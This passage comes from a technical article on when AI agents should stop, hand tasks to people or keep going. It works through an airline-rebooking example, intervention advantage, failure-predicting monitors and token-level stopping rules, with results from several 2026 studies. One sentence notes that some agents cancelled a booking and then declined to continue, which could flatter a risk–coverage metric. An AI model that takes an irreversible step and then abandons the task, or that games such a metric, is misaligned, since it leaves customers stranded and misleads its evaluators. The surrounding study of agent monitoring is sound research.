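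These were outside monitors, and an agent's own confidence might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good overall AUROC as evidence that an agent can judge when to abandon an attempt.

### Before and after the cancellation

Suppose the airline has no exchange option, so the agent has to cancel the customer's seat before it can book the earlier flight. Moving her successfully is worth 1, and leaving her without a flight is worth −5. Both before and after the cancellation, the agent is 0.7 confident that the new booking will go through, and this confidence is well calibrated.

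| Moment | Value of continuing | Value of stopping | Stopping minus continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cancellation | 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| After the cancellation | 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 | −5 | −4.2 |

Before the cancellation the agent should stop, because the customer keeps her old seat. Afterwards it should go on, because stopping leaves her with no seat at all. If stopping is worth $s$ instead of zero, the earlier threshold becomes

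$$p \;\ge\; \frac{K+s}{K+1}.$$

With $K = 5$, the threshold is 0.83 before the cancellation and 0 after it. If the airline would restore the old seat for a fee that makes stopping worth −2, the threshold after the cancellation is 0.5.

A risk–coverage curve counts a declined action as one less action carried out and assigns it no harm, wherever in the task the agent declines. Lin and colleagues list this among the curve's limitations for agents, since stopping midway can leave work half done or follow a step that nobody can reverse. An agent that cancels first and then declines, as several did in AgentAbstain, could even improve its curve by doing so.

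A warning is useful only while somebody can still act on it. Lin and colleagues call this property *earliness*. Suppose 100 rebookings fail, and the agent's confidence drops below the threshold in 80 of them. In 50 of those 80, it drops only after the agent has cancelled the original booking. The agent predicted 80 percent of the failures, but only 30 warnings came in time to save the original seat. An evaluator can measure earliness by marking the first irreversible step in each task and counting only the warnings before it.

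Warnings tend to come late. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B made its first mistake on average about a third of the way through an attempt, with an average confidence of 0.86 in the mistaken action. Llama made its first mistake about a fifth of the way through, with an average confidence of 0.84. The agents later recovered from the mistake in about 60 percent of these attempts, but only 10 percent of them succeeded for Qwen and 8 percent for Llama, apparently because the repairs used up the remaining steps. *ReDAct*, which passes single decisions to a larger model when the smaller one is uncertain, also made most of its ALFWorld calls to the larger model late, when the smaller one was well into a failing attempt. With GPT-5.2 as the larger model and Qwen3-80B as the smaller, it succeeded on 80.8 percent of tasks, compared with 77.0 percent when it called GPT-5.2 at random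 steps.

### Intervention advantage

The last column of the cancellation table is an example of what Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call *intervention advantage*. For an intervention $i$, such as stopping or handing over to a person, and a history $h$ of everything that has happened in the task so far, it is

$$A_i(h) = E[U \mid \text{intervene with } i,\, h] - E[U \mid \text{continue},\, h],$$

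where $U$ is the utility of the final result, including the cost of intervening. Stepping in is better than continuing whenever this is positive.

The advantage depends on why the task might fail, not only on how likely it is to fail. Suppose the agent has already cancelled the seat, its confidence is still 0.7, and a clerk could take over for a penalty of 0.2. If the agent is struggling with the airline's payment form, the clerk might succeed 95 percent of the time. Handing over is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is 1.3 more than continuing. If the danger is that the flight will sell out, the clerk has the same 0.7 chance as the agent, and handing over is worth 0.2 less than continuing. Because the agent's confidence is 0.7 in both cases, no threshold on it can get both right.

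Intervention advantage is hard to estimate because the company records only the result of the option taken, as with declined refunds. Comparing past tasks that clerks took over with those they left alone doesn't reliably estimate it, since clerks may take over the hardest ones.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in ALFWorld by replaying each attempt to a chosen point and then running every option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They measured *regret* as the average shortfall from the best of the three results, whereas Wang and colleagues calculated it from the agent's own estimates. A controller trained to predict whether the agent would fail had a regret of 0.513. Training it to predict the utility of handing over instead, with nothing else changed, reduced the regret to 0.094.

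Their data also contain many pairs like the two clerk cases. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46 percent of the time and quitting was best 48 percent of the time. Recalibration couldn't separate these cases. It cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret at 0.318.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, controllers could hand tasks over to GPT-5.4. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48 percent of tasks and had a 37 percent success rate. A controller trained on the results of handing over handed over only 35 percent and had a 45 percent success rate, compared with 40 percent for handing over every task. But a failure subtracted as much utility as a success added, and the better controller's average utility was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting every task at the start.

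The improvement was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was just having the same model check its answer. The method also needs an environment that the evaluator can rewind, such as the company's sandbox.

### A pilot test for interventions

A cheaper test measures the average effect of intervening without replaying anything. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, run the same tasks with and without a monitor that steps in when it predicts failure. Let $p$ be the failure rate without the monitor, $r$ the share of those failures that it rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

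$$pr - (1-p)d, \qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

One monitor predicted an agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.94. It either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned the agent that it was likely to fail. On HotpotQA, these interruptions lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 percent to at most 38.5 percent, because they caused many attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

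On ALFWorld, a pilot with 50 tasks gave $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$ for Qwen-3-8B, so intervening should help if the agent fails more than 82 percent of the time. It failed 89 percent of the time, and on the full set of 202 tasks the warnings raised its success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. The estimate of $d$ was very rough because an agent with that failure rate succeeds on only about five of 50 tasks, which leaves few successes for the monitor to disrupt. For an agent that usually succeeds, the pilot would estimate $d$ well but $r$ poorly.

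### Rules for stopping during a task

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a stopping rule for models that write out their reasoning. A small network reads the model's internal activity after every token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops as soon as this estimate falls below a fixed reward for abstaining.

In a test on competition mathematics problems, each rule left 90 percent of the problems unanswered. Phi-3 got 64 percent of the rest right with the new rule, against 34 percent with the best rule that decided whether to stop only before starting or at one fixed point. For Qwen2.5-Math, the figures were 91 and 75 percent. With exact estimates, the new rule provably never does worse than always finishing. It can do worse than waiting for a later checkpoint, because an attempt that looks poor now may recover.

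A fixed reward for stopping is reasonable when the agent only abandons its reasoning, because that has no side effects. It isn't reasonable for the rebooking, where the value of stopping drops from 0 to −5 once the agent cancels the seat. A rule with a fixed threshold of 0.83 would stop at 0.7 both before and after the cancellation, and stopping after it would be badly wrong. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the reward depend on the state of the task, but they haven't tested this.

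Stopping can be wasteful even when every step is reversible, because it discards work. Srinivasan and colleagues used their recorded runs to work out what would happen if a monitor stopped the least promising half of attempts at 20,000 tokens and restarted them, with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. In the largest set of runs, this would have solved 41.5 percent of tasks, compared with 46.2 percent if every attempt had continued. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of agent, limit and threshold.

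These restarts began from nothing, whereas in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) the new attempt can use the code edits from the abandoned one. Srinivasan and colleagues report that in one test this raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, while restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8 percent. Likewise, when a booking agent stops halfway through a rebooking, the clerk needs to know that the old seat is already gone.
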